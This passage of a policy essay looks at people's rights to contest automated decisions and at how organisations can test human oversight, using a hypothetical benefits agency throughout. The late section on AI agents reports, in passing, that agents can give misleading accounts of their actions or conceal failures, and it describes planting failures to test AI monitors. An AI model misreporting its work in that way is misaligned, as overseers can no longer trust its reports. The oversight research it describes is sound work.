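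In a similar example from Taylor, a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. The bank may regard a loan history as evidence of responsible borrowing, or the history may matter only because it correlates with wealth. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that a justification has to connect the system's behaviour to its purpose, which a list of possible changes does not do.

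The agency is meant to pay people who earn less than $1,200 a month. Another hypothetical claimant earns $1,150 and has lived at his address for one year. His records are accurate, but his score is 0.49 and the agency refuses him. It could truthfully tell him that it would have paid him if he had earned $50 less or lived there a year longer. He already qualifies, so neither change should be necessary.

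## The right to contest and the right to be an exception

The claimant who earns $1,150 a month knows why the agency refused him, and his records are accurate. He wants to contest the decision, which means having the agency reconsider it on grounds that he puts forward himself. His ground is that the law makes anyone who earns less than $1,200 eligible.

Another explanation would not help him, and neither would a right to correct his data, which contains no errors. If he asked for human review, an officer might look at his score of 0.49 and refuse him again without considering his argument. A right to contest would oblige someone to answer that argument. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes the difference between explaining a decision and contesting it as partly one of control, since an organization chooses what to explain, while the person contesting the decision chooses what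 to question.

People can contest the facts, how a rule was applied, or the rule itself. A person might also accept that a rule works well for most people but argue that it does not fit her. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, propose a separate right for people in that position.

### Rules, standards and grounds

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, as the EU does. They model the right on due process, the constitutional principle that a government must notify people of action against them and hear their objections. They would extend the right to decisions by companies. American proposals had mostly tried to regulate whole systems in advance, for instance through audits, and Kaminski and Urban want the individual right in addition to such regulation.

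They argue that contesting gives people some control over decisions about their lives and can make those decisions seem more legitimate. It also lets people object without withdrawing. A borrower who refuses to let a program score her may have to find another lender, but one who contests a low score might still get the loan.

A legislature that creates such a right has to choose between a rule and a standard. A contestation rule fixes the details in advance, such as the deadline for complaining. A contestation standard says only that people may contest, and leaves someone else to work out how. The legislature also has to decide whether to specify the grounds on which a challenge can succeed or only the procedure. The benefits agency might express the four combinations like this:

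| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | "Write to us within 30 days. We will reply within 14." | "Write to us within 30 days. We will pay you if you show that we counted a payment wrongly." |
| Standard | "You may contest this decision." | "You may contest this decision if it was unreasonable." |

If a rule says only that people may contest a decision, the agency can answer every objection with a form letter. A more detailed rule makes this evasion easier to detect, but a list of grounds for contesting can omit the one that somebody needs. The man who earns $1,150, for example, could not win if the only ground were a wrongly counted payment.

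Contesting a decision also depends on several steps working in sequence. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarizes a model by Lyons and colleagues in which the organization notifies the person of the decision, tells her she can contest it, explains it, gives her a way to object, and then reviews the decision. Michigan's fraud program failed at the first step for people who never saw its messages.

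More thorough procedures take more time. If one in ten of the agency's 4,000 refused claimants objects, a twenty-minute review of each case on paper would take 133 hours a year, while a two-hour hearing for each would take 800. The agency might keep hearings for cases that depend on whether someone is telling the truth, such as when a claimant says they sold a car for cash.

### What European and British law provide

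Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people can contest solely automated decisions that rely on a contract or their consent. *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* (Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues) points out that a company cannot use its terms of service to make people waive this right. Some legal scholars regard it as the most important of the article's safeguards, and Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, calls it the apex of people's tools against automated decisions. But the right is close to a bare standard, because Article 22 specifies neither grounds nor a procedure for contesting a decision.

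Other EU laws give people less power to contest decisions. Svetlichnaya (2025), in *Approaches adopted to the “right to contest” AI decisions*, compares the European Commission's proposal for a directive on consumer credit with the final text of October 2023. The proposal gave borrowers a right to contest an automated credit assessment. The final text lets them "request a review" instead, although lenders must also tell them how to contest the decision. A lender could claim to have reviewed a refusal without answering the borrower's objection. The AI Act contains no right to contest, so someone who receives an explanation under Article 86 needs another law to act on it.

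In 2020 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization that includes all the EU's members, recommended a stronger right. It said the process for contesting a decision should be affordable and include a chance to be heard, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision. Its AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states to give people enough information to contest decisions and to offer effective remedies when the use of AI violates human rights.

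*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, specifies what some of Britain's Article 22C safeguards require. The organization must explain the particular decision instead of repeating a general privacy notice. The reviewer should consider new evidence as well as the data the program used. The organization must respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex. Random spot checks do not count as human intervention, because the person affected has to be able to start the review.

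The draft gives much less detail on contesting a decision. An organization needs a clear process for it, but the draft sets no grounds and does not require an answer to each objection. Public Law Project had warned in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the bill might miss an opportunity to clarify these safeguards. If an officer really considered the claim, the safeguards do not apply, and the claimant must rely on whatever ordinary appeal the benefits law provides.

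### Why every data-driven rule has exceptions

The man who earns $1,150 is an exception to the rule in the agency's program, which works for most claimants but not for him. Cen and Raghavan argue that every data-driven rule fails some people. Developers usually train a program to reduce its average error, and then judge it by its accuracy, which is also an average. A program can do very well by both measures and still be wrong about a particular person. Cen and Raghavan describe four ways this can happen, which might affect the agency as follows:

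- Sampling bias: the old records contain very few people who sold a car.
- Limited capacity: the program can only add up income and years at an address, so it cannot learn that the address stops mattering once someone's income is certain.
- Distribution shift: the records date from before the town's main employer closed.
- Partial observability: the bank statement shows a payment of $900 but not what it was for.

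The agency cannot list the exceptions in advance, because if it could, it would correct the rule for them. They need not belong to any group that discrimination law protects, and who they are can change whenever the agency retrains the program, since adding even one record can sometimes change its predictions completely.

Cen and Raghavan think that data-driven rules need special attention because of their scale, even though rules that people make have exceptions too. A job applicant whose CV puts off one manager may impress another, but if every employer uses the same program, they may all reject her. Mistakes can also carry over from one program to the next. If a welfare agency trains its next program only on people it paid, the data will leave out the people it wrongly refused, and the new program may refuse them as well.

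### How much care a decision requires

The right to be an exception forbids the decision-maker to assume that the rule fits the person, and it requires care in proportion to the harm the decision could do. It does not guarantee a correct decision. Cen and Raghavan compare the right to American law on the death penalty. In 1976 the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender's character and circumstances before imposing such a severe punishment.

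How much care the decision-maker owes depends on individualization, uncertainty and harm. Individualization is how much relevant information about the person the rule uses. More is usually better, but too much can leave few or no comparable people. A medical program may find hundreds of earlier patients of the same age, height and weight as a new patient, but none if it also has to match her weight in every year of her life.

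Uncertainty can be epistemic, meaning that more information would reduce it, or aleatoric, meaning that no information available at the time could. A college that knows everything about an applicant still cannot know whom she will befriend or whether she will have to take a part-time job. The more harm a decision could do, the less uncertainty of either kind is acceptable. Cen and Raghavan imagine using a program to decide at birth whether to confine someone for life as a future murderer. However much data the program had about the baby, too much would remain unknowable to justify the confinement.

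The claimant with the car has a strong case on all three factors. The refusal may leave her unable to pay the rent, so the harm is serious. The program counted her $900 as wages without any information about where it came from. A 46 per cent chance is close to even, and almost all the uncertainty is epistemic, because her income is already fixed and a telephone call could establish it. The agency therefore owed her an inquiry before it refused.

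Lowering the threshold to one in six, which the relative harm of the two kinds of error might justify, would also have got her paid. But if she had sold the car for $2,700, her score would have been 0.10 and the agency would still have refused her. Cen and Raghavan's test covers that case better because it takes into account whether the program had the information it needed, as well as how certain its prediction was.

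The right also differs from a right to have mistakes corrected. If the claimant really had earned $1,500, the refusal would have been correct, but the agency would still have violated her right by refusing on a 46 per cent chance without checking. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a program that recommends sentences by flipping a coin, which nobody should use even though some of its recommendations will be right. Conversely, an agency that telephoned the claimant, asked for a receipt and had good reason to disbelieve her could be mistaken without violating the right. This distinction helps defendants who are denied bail, because they can never prove they would have come to court.

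A low-stakes decision needs far less care. Suppose a supermarket uses a program to decide which customers get a $2 coupon, based only on last month's purchases. The program has little information about each customer and is often wrong about who would use the coupon. But a customer it overlooks loses only $2, so the supermarket need not investigate or hear objections. If the same program set the price of basic groceries at every shop in town, customers would have a much stronger claim to an investigation and a hearing.

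The test is harder to apply when helping one person harms another. Cen and Raghavan tell decision-makers to choose the less harmful outcome when they are too uncertain. But a housing office with one flat and two families in need can house only one of them, so either choice does serious harm. Individualization can also reduce privacy, because a person may have to reveal an illness or a family dispute to show that a rule does not fit her.

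### How someone would claim to be an exception

Before using a program, the decision-maker would have to assess the possible harm, justify how much information the program uses, and show either that uncertainty affects the decision or that the deciding official knows about the uncertainty. Someone who contests a decision would follow a three-stage procedure that Cen and Raghavan adapt from American employment discrimination law.

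The claimant would first show that the agency had neglected one of those duties, for example by treating 46 per cent as a firm "no". The agency could reply that it lacks the staff to investigate 10,000 claims. She could still win by proposing a workable alternative, such as telephoning only people with scores above 0.3 whom the agency is about to refuse. If there are 600 of them, ten-minute calls would take 100 hours a year.

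This procedure would shift much of the burden of proof. Cen and Raghavan complain that institutions can now defend a program by pointing to its overall accuracy. In Eric Loomis's case, the Wisconsin court allowed COMPAS to use his gender because this made the program more accurate. Cen and Raghavan object that average accuracy could not show whether the score was suitable for Loomis.

### What a high success rate means

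Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory challenges to algorithmic decisions from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. Challengers won 102 (85 per cent) of the 120 cases that had ended. They won 101 of the 109 cases in which they had obtained some evidence about how the system behaved, and only 1 of the 11 in which they had none.

Few refused claimants could expect such odds. Many of the cases came from regulators' enforcement actions, news investigations and campaign groups, which tend to pick strong cases. A settlement counted as a win only if it was worth at least $50,000. Part of the effect of evidence also comes from how Stewart classified the cases. Stewart counted challengers as having partial access to evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about a system, and as having none if their claims remained general. Vague cases are likely to lose anyway. Stewart accepts that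 there are almost certainly strong selection effects and does not conclude that access to evidence causes people to win.

Even a complete record of ordinary appeals would not reveal how many decisions are wrong. Two agencies could have identical appeal figures and very different error rates:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 300 | 1,500 |
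| Appeals by people wrongly refused | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals by people rightly refused | 50 | 50 |
| Successful appeals | 95 | 95 |
| Success rate of appeals | 63% | 63% |
| Share of all refusals that are wrong | 7.5% | 37.5% |

The success rate depends on who appeals and on how well the reviewers judge those cases. Assuming that 63 per cent of all refusals were wrong would overstate agency A's error rate more than eightfold. Each agency would have to recheck a random sample of unappealed refusals to find its true error rate.

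Michigan did something close to this when it reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed about 34,000 that the program had made without human involvement, which shows that a lack of appeals is not evidence of accuracy.

The ICO's draft treats frequent reversals as a sign that a program may be faulty. Frequent reversals are a sensible reason to investigate, but an agency could reduce them by making appeals so difficult that people with good cases give up.

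### Who appeals, and whether errors fall

In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq argues that individual appeals can make unfairness worse. During the pandemic in 2020, the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams and estimated grades for about 175,000 students, partly from their schools' past data. Students could not appeal against the predictive part of the grade. Huq understands why they wanted to, but expects that richer families would have used appeals the most.

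Suppose an algorithm gives 100 students at private schools and 900 at state schools grades that are too low. If 40 per cent of the private students and 10 per cent of the state students appeal, and all of them win, 60 private students and 810 state students still have the wrong grade. Private students whose grades were too high have no reason to complain, so they keep those grades. Huq concludes that appeals could widen the gap the algorithm created.

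The argument is strongest for grades, because students compete for the same university places. In a benefits system with enough money for everyone who qualifies, a wealthier claimant's successful appeal takes nothing from a poorer one. Huq also acknowledges that advocacy groups could change who appeals. The free experts Vredenburgh recommends could do the same. Huq is making a prediction rather than reporting measurements, but the prediction is plausible for any procedure that demands time and confidence.

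Huq also worries that appeals may add errors. He cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that human review of even simple statistical tools tends to increase mistakes. Appeals differ from general review because the people affected select the cases. At agency A, two-thirds of the 150 appeals come from people who were wrongly refused. An officer who decided all 150 by tossing a coin would correct about 50 errors and add about 25.

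Appeals can create more errors than they correct if most come from people with bad cases. Suppose 1,000 families appeal against a grade and only 50 of the grades are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of the wrong grades and wrongly changes 4 per cent of the right ones will correct 30 and introduce 38 new errors. So an institution cannot tell whether appeals reduce errors without knowing who makes them. It can make a reduction more likely by asking for new evidence, such as a receipt or a piece of coursework that nobody marked, provided that poorer people can obtain it too.

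### Leaving the work to the person harmed

Contesting a decision takes effort from someone who may just have lost her income. Stewart describes five ways the attempt can fail. The person may not know why the agency refused her, or may know but have no evidence to test the reason. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it. The reviewer may have no published standards for judging her appeal. Or she may win, but nobody corrects the record. Stewart thinks most research and regulation has dealt only with the first problem, the lack of an explanation.

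Stewart proposes a right to query the program, which would supply the missing evidence. The person affected could change an input, run her case again and see whether the result changed, without learning how the program works. The claimant could remove the $900 and see that the program would then have paid her. She could show that result to a reviewer, and would not need to file a lawsuit to get it.

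People could also use unlimited queries to learn how to deceive a fraud check, and a claimant who does not suspect that the car money mattered would not know to remove it. Stewart would let licensed representatives do the testing in high-risk areas, which might reduce both problems, but the person affected would still have to notice that something was wrong and ask for help. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that whoever operates the system should bear the burden of proof. A claimant would then only have to raise a credible objection, and the agency would have to defend the refusal.

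### Faults spread over many cases

A person who contests a decision about herself sees only that decision. In 2023 the EEOC, the American employment regulator, reached a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup, a company whose hiring software had filtered out applicants over 55. According to Stewart, the evidence came from comparing results across many applicants. A rejected 58-year-old could not have shown the pattern from her own file alone. Courts do not always help, because their remedies generally concern a decision's effects on specific individuals, according to Verfassungsblog.

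But one appeal can also lead an institution to a fault that affects thousands. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes this argument for letting people contest the American government's use of AI, and adds that finding such errors can save money in the long run. Whether others benefit depends on what happens after someone wins. If the agency only pays the claimant, the program will go on counting car sales as wages. If the officer reports the cause, the agency can search its refusals for other one-off payments and reopen those claims, including those of people who never appealed.

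A right to contest could require that search and could also let people object together, so that no single claimant had to detect the pattern. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024) describes collective challenges as an important safeguard against erroneous and arbitrary decisions. Huq would rely mainly on compulsory audits or an ombudsman, because people complain about their own losses, which are not a representative sample of errors. Audits would find more of the faults that follow a pattern, but an auditor who checks a sample of 400 refusals will probably not see the file of the claimant with the car.

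### Whether a human must reconsider

European and British law entitle people to human intervention when they challenge a solely automated decision. One reason is that a person can consider something nobody planned for. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a judge who learns that a defendant has dependents, and contrast this with data-driven rules whose inputs are fixed. The agency's scoring program has fixed inputs, with no field for a receipt, but a language model can read the receipt and the claimant's letter.

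People may still trust a human more than a program. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes, then asked 223 participants about a city looking for illegal rentals. Participants thought a human working with a program was more capable and better-intentioned than a program alone, and those who thought the decision-maker was capable tended to find the process fairer. Earlier comparisons had been inconclusive. But participants were judging who should make the original decision, so the study does not show that they would insist on a human for an appeal.

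The best reviewer for a challenge depends on its grounds. A second program could match the claimant's receipt to the $900 and reverse her refusal within minutes. For the man who earns $1,150, running the same program again would only produce another 0.49, so his reviewer, whether a person or a program, needs permission to apply the statute instead of the score. An objection that the 0.5 threshold is too harsh has to reach the agency's leaders, because neither an ordinary caseworker nor the program has the power to change it.

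A language model may give in to people who argue with it, as one did in Suttle and Lillis's tests. The agency could therefore let a program grant only the objections that documents clearly support and send the rest to an officer, so that nobody would lose an appeal without a person considering it. If the program granted 70 of agency A's 150 appeals, the officers would have nearly twice as long for each of the remaining 80.

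## Oversight by institutions instead of case-by-case reviewers

Before any officer opened the claimant's file, the agency had bought the program, set its threshold at 0.5 and allowed about twelve minutes for each claim. An officer can correct the $900, but she didn't choose the program, the threshold or the time allowed. Some writers therefore think the duty to correct and justify decisions should fall first on the organization.

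### Two flaws in policies on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues for this view in detail. The 41 policies Green reviewed, which Crick cites, include laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions that a program makes alone, fourteen emphasize officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

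The first flaw he finds is that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. An agency can escape a rule that covers only "solely" automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Officials with real discretion tend to override programs in the wrong cases, as most of the bail judges did. Policies that ask for meaningful input often rely on explanations of the program's output to help the reviewer, but some studies found that explanations made people trust wrong outputs more.

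The second flaw follows from the first. People who believe a reviewer will catch the errors worry less about whether the agency should use the program at all, and they blame the reviewer when it does harm. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system.

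He also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*. The Wisconsin court praised risk scores for helping judges, which scores can do only if they are allowed to change some sentences, but it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score.

Better reviewers would fix only the first flaw. Green argues that if officers caught every false match, critics would find it harder to object to police using face recognition at all.

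### Justifying the program first

Green wants agencies to justify a program in writing before they use it for important decisions. Some uses, such as predictive policing, might be off limits however accurate the program is. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs, and whether the program is open to inspection and has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness.

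| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program is not trustworthy | People decide, with the program's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Program is trustworthy | The program makes most or all decisions | People decide, with the program's help only if research shows a benefit |

The benefits agency's income limit leaves little to discretion, so a well-tested program could make most decisions about who meets it. Judging whether a home is safe for a child requires much more discretion.

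If the agency plans to have officers review the program, it must also show that their review works. Green suggests testing the arrangement first on members of the public, which is quick, and then on practitioners. The agency would publish its findings and could not start using the program until the public or an elected body approved. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report how they would use the technology, and the council decides after a public meeting.

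This proposal holds the program to a much higher standard than the officers it would replace. Suppose officers working alone wrongly refuse 600 qualified claimants a year, and the program would wrongly refuse 300. Every six months of deliberation would then result in 150 more wrongful refusals. The agency should have to publish its officers' current error rate beside the program's, so that voters can see the harm a delay would cause.

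Green also says that if a program ignores something relevant, the agency should fix the program or stop using it. This is good advice when everyone knows the missing factor matters, but it helps less with the people Cen and Raghavan call exceptions, whose circumstances nobody thought to list.

### The trouble with dividing the work

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up an early list, for air traffic control, of what humans and machines each do better. It said machines were better at routine, repetitive work and humans were better at improvising. Crootof and colleagues criticize policymakers for relying on such lists but accept that the lists contain some truth.

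Their example of how a mixed system can still fail is the USS *John McCain*, an American destroyer that collided with another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain often ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this mode switched off safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realizing it. A notice showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman saw that the wrong station was steering.

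The captain did the right thing by the logic of the list, which says a human should take over when the machine proves unreliable, but his taking over created the new danger. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

### What railways, reactors and medical devices require

Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers specify the person's role and then regulate the whole system around that person. They take three American models from safety engineering.

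Railway regulators require systems that stop trains automatically to warn the operator before she has to act, tell her promptly what the system did and why, and keep her actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience. Nuclear regulators require certain applicants to design control rooms according to current research on how people work with machines, and leave the details to 563 pages of guidelines. Manufacturers of some medical devices must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively, and under official guidance they should consider conditions such as poor light and noise.

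The railway rule about assumptions would suit the benefits agency well. The agency assumes that an officer with twelve minutes will notice that a $900 payment was made only once. If the agency had to write that assumption down, someone could check it.

The organization can also place conflicting demands on a reviewer. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids. The company that runs it insists that doctors make the decision, but a doctor who overrules a high-risk score may face prosecution. Training cannot resolve that conflict. An officer who must clear forty claims a day and also investigate every doubtful one faces a milder version of it.

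These models come from fields where failures can kill people, and Crootof and colleagues concede that such costly regulation may be harder to justify elsewhere. A wrongful refusal is also harder to notice than a train crash because it looks like any other refusal, so an agency has to look for its failures.

### Planting errors in the queue

An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by giving them cases whose answers it already knows. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends regularly measuring what share of planted faults reviewers catch, both to test them and to keep them in practice. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's guidance on auditing AI, suggests "mystery shopping", where an organization supplies deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

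Suppose the agency has officers review all 4,000 refusals a year, of which 300 are wrong. The agency takes 500 old claims that investigators have checked thoroughly, changes the names and mixes them into the queue as refusals. Refusal is wrong for 100 of these claims and right for the other 400. The officers overturn 70 of the 100 wrong refusals and 12 (3 per cent) of the 400 right ones.

If they perform equally well on real claims, they correct 210 wrongful refusals a year and create 111 wrongful awards (3 per cent of 3,700). Total errors among the refused claims fall from 300 to 201.

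The 400 sound refusals are as important as the planted errors. Without them, the agency would know that its officers catch 70 per cent of mistakes but not whether they do more harm than good. The number of sound refusals also matters. The officers changed 12 of the 400, so the true rate at which they change sound refusals could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5.2 per cent. That means between 60 and 190 wrongful awards, which is fewer than the 210 corrections even at the top of the range. If the agency had used only 40 sound refusals and the officers had changed one, the plausible range would have been almost zero to 13 per cent, too wide to show whether corrections outnumbered wrongful awards.

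Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Suppose 50 of the 100 were mistyped wages, which an officer can find in the file, and 50 were payments like the car money, which she can find only by phoning the claimant. The officers caught 48 of the first kind and 22 of the second. If 60 of the 300 real errors are mistyped wages and 240 need a call, the officers can expect to correct about 163, not 210. If wrongful awards were at the high end of their range, review would then add more errors than it corrected.

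An agency that wants a good result could plant only typing mistakes, so someone else should choose the errors. The telephone cases also need people to play the claimants, or an officer who makes the call will discover the test. At twelve minutes each, the 500 claims take 100 hours of officers' time, on top of the 800 hours they already spend on refusals.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of testing with a checklist, which is much cheaper. A checklist might cover whether the reviewer has learned about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. An agency could meet both requirements even if its officers catch no errors. But experiments require specialists, their results may not apply to another office, and nobody has established how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues suggest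 starting with a checklist and testing where its results are unclear. Testing from the start would be safer for a program whose decisions can leave people unable to pay their rent.

### Logs, audits and limits

Recording overrides takes less effort than planting errors, because the agency collects the records during its normal work. Under the ICO's guidance, organizations should log each override with its reasons, set target accuracy rates and tolerances before testing, and give reviewers manageable caseloads. The guidance also recommends having a way to re-examine decisions in case one reviewer has made serious mistakes.

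*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the override rate with the program's measured error rate. If a program makes mistakes and its reviewer never overrides it, she isn't reviewing. The comparison is less useful for reviewers who do override. The officers in the planted-error test would overturn 321 of the 4,000 real refusals, or 8 per cent. An officer who overturned 8 per cent at random would have the same rate, but would correct only 24 wrong refusals and overturn 296 right ones. The agency needs both the comparison and the planted-error test. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends a third measure, checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. It uses the term "fictional human oversight" for an arrangement that only looks like control.

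Green wants agencies to use these logs to look for racial disparities. Suppose officers overturn 9 per cent of refusals for native-born claimants and 5 per cent for those born abroad. The officers may be biased, or the program may make fewer mistakes about people born abroad. The agency could find out by planting pairs of claims that differ only in the place of birth.

Testing the officers also misses the errors that never reach them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a small experiment on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs an organization sends for review, though it did not test any reviewers. If the agency's filter flags 60 per cent of errors and officers catch 70 per cent of those, the whole process catches 42 per cent. To measure that figure directly, the agency would have to plant its test errors before the filter.

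*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into layers. In its example of a hiring program, speech-recognition software makes more mistakes with some applicants, which distorts their scores. The person handling an application can ignore the score and judge the applicant independently. A second group watches results across many applications and can switch the scoring off. A compliance team can do the same and propose a repair. Each layer reports to the others.

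Nobody can learn from these tests why the rule is right. The agency has to publish the rule with its reasons: "We count any payment into a bank account as wages unless you tell us otherwise, because nine in ten such payments are." Someone who has just sold a car would then know to tell the agency that the payment wasn't wages, and voters could object to the rule without first losing a benefit. The agency could also test the reasons given in its letters. Each year it could take 200 letters, remove the stated ground from each claim, decide the claims again and publish how often the result changes.

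Finally, the agency can set limits in advance, as Scotland does. The ICO suggests returning to manual review when results fall outside the agreed tolerances.

### Agents that act too fast to approve

Limits matter more when the program is an AI agent, which carries out a series of steps by itself. An agent at the benefits agency might request bank records, classify each payment, write to the claimant with a question, read the reply and draft the decision. If it takes 40 steps for each of 10,000 claims a year, it takes 400,000 steps. An officer who spent fifteen seconds approving each one would need almost 1,700 hours, most of a working year, and would understand very little of what she approved.

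Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who have to approve one prompt after another stop paying attention. They also lose the skills needed to notice mistakes, because the agent now does the work that kept those skills fresh. In one study the paper cites, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Agents can also give misleading accounts of their actions, or reports that conceal failures.

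Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important points and to help people understand again what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate the job, teach staff to recognize fatigue, and preserve their skills. These measures seem sensible, but there is little evidence yet about how well they work with agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on overseeing AI is theory or controlled studies with mostly artificial checking tasks.

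Baum and Laux think oversight in advance may remain workable where agents act too quickly for anyone to step in. They compare it to overseeing a self-driving car's emergency brake. Nobody can intervene in the instant the brake operates, but someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand and change the setting after seeing how it performs.

The agency could let its agent read records, ask claimants questions and pay ordinary claims, but require an officer's decision before the agent refuses anyone or recovers money. It also needs limits on the agent's total payments, because an agent that misreads a new form could pay hundreds of people wrongly without exceeding the limit on any single payment. If the agency normally approves about 115 claims a week, it could make the agent stop at 150 until someone has looked into the increase. Limits catch only problems that somebody anticipated, so officers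 would still have to read some cases from beginning to end.

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors already do most of the reviewing of AI research and development at the companies that build the most advanced models, and pass suspicious cases to people. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, planted failures in records of real agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors would miss. As of November 2026, nobody had published a comparable test of the people who receive the monitors' warnings. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people, and the time from an agent's action to its repair.

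People therefore still correct errors, but they do so by setting limits, deciding a few consequential steps and investigating warnings. Their role in giving reasons changes less. The claimant needs to know only that the agent classified $900 as wages at one of its 40 steps, and why the agency lets it refuse to count that payment as anything else. A log of what the agent did can show the classification, and is safer to rely on than the agent's own summary. The officials who authorized the refusal have to explain why it is allowed.

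### Excuses, averages and shared blame

An institution that supervises itself may be too lenient. Michigan's unemployment agency collected penalties from the people it accused, so it had little financial reason to look for false accusations. Other institutions may not realize that a program is making decisions, like many of the employers the ICO spoke to. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organization can always defend its own arrangement in hindsight as the best available.

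An outside body could choose the planted errors and publish the results, which would make it harder for organizations to make excuses. Crootof and colleagues suggest penalties for organizations that misdescribe what their human reviewers are for. Green's requirement of public approval helps too, but voters may approve a harsh program that is unfair to the people who claim the benefit, particularly if they never expect to claim it themselves.

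Another objection is that good average results don't answer an individual's complaint. If officers correct 163 of the 300 wrongful refusals, 137 people still go without their money. The agency can truthfully tell each of them that its process passed an independent test, but the claimant with the car wants to know about the $900, which the test result doesn't cover.

Responsibility can also be divided among so many people that nobody feels it. An officer who notices three car sales in a week may assume that the auditors are tracking them, while the auditors wait for officers to report something. The agency's leaders can blame the vendor, and the vendor can cite the test that the agency approved. Moving the duty upwards, as Green proposes, corrects the injustice of blaming a detective or a ship's captain for a system that others chose. But an institution cannot feel responsible for a mistake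 as a person can, so the agency could name one official who must approve the program, receives the officers' reports and can switch the program off. Officers would keep a narrower duty to report what they see, and would answer for ignoring it.

### What a person can still demand

If independent tests show that the agency's process makes fewer mistakes than its officers would, the claimant no longer has accuracy as a reason to insist on an officer from the start. She might still have another reason if she accepts the argument that only a fellow citizen should judge her.

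She keeps her other claims. She needs to know that a program was involved, which facts and rule led to the refusal, and how to correct a wrong fact. She is also entitled to an answer to her objection from someone who can change the result. The man who earns $1,150 needs that person to apply the statute, however accurate the program is on average. The agency must still inquire, in proportion to the harm, before it refuses anyone on a 46 per cent chance. In Britain, passing a test also would not exempt the agency from the safeguards for automated decisions.

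Green argues that a right to human intervention helps people only after a decision has harmed them, and that many cannot use it. That is a good reason for the agency to look for errors itself, but not to ignore the people who find them. When the claimant wins her appeal, the agency can add a case with a car sale like hers to next year's test.
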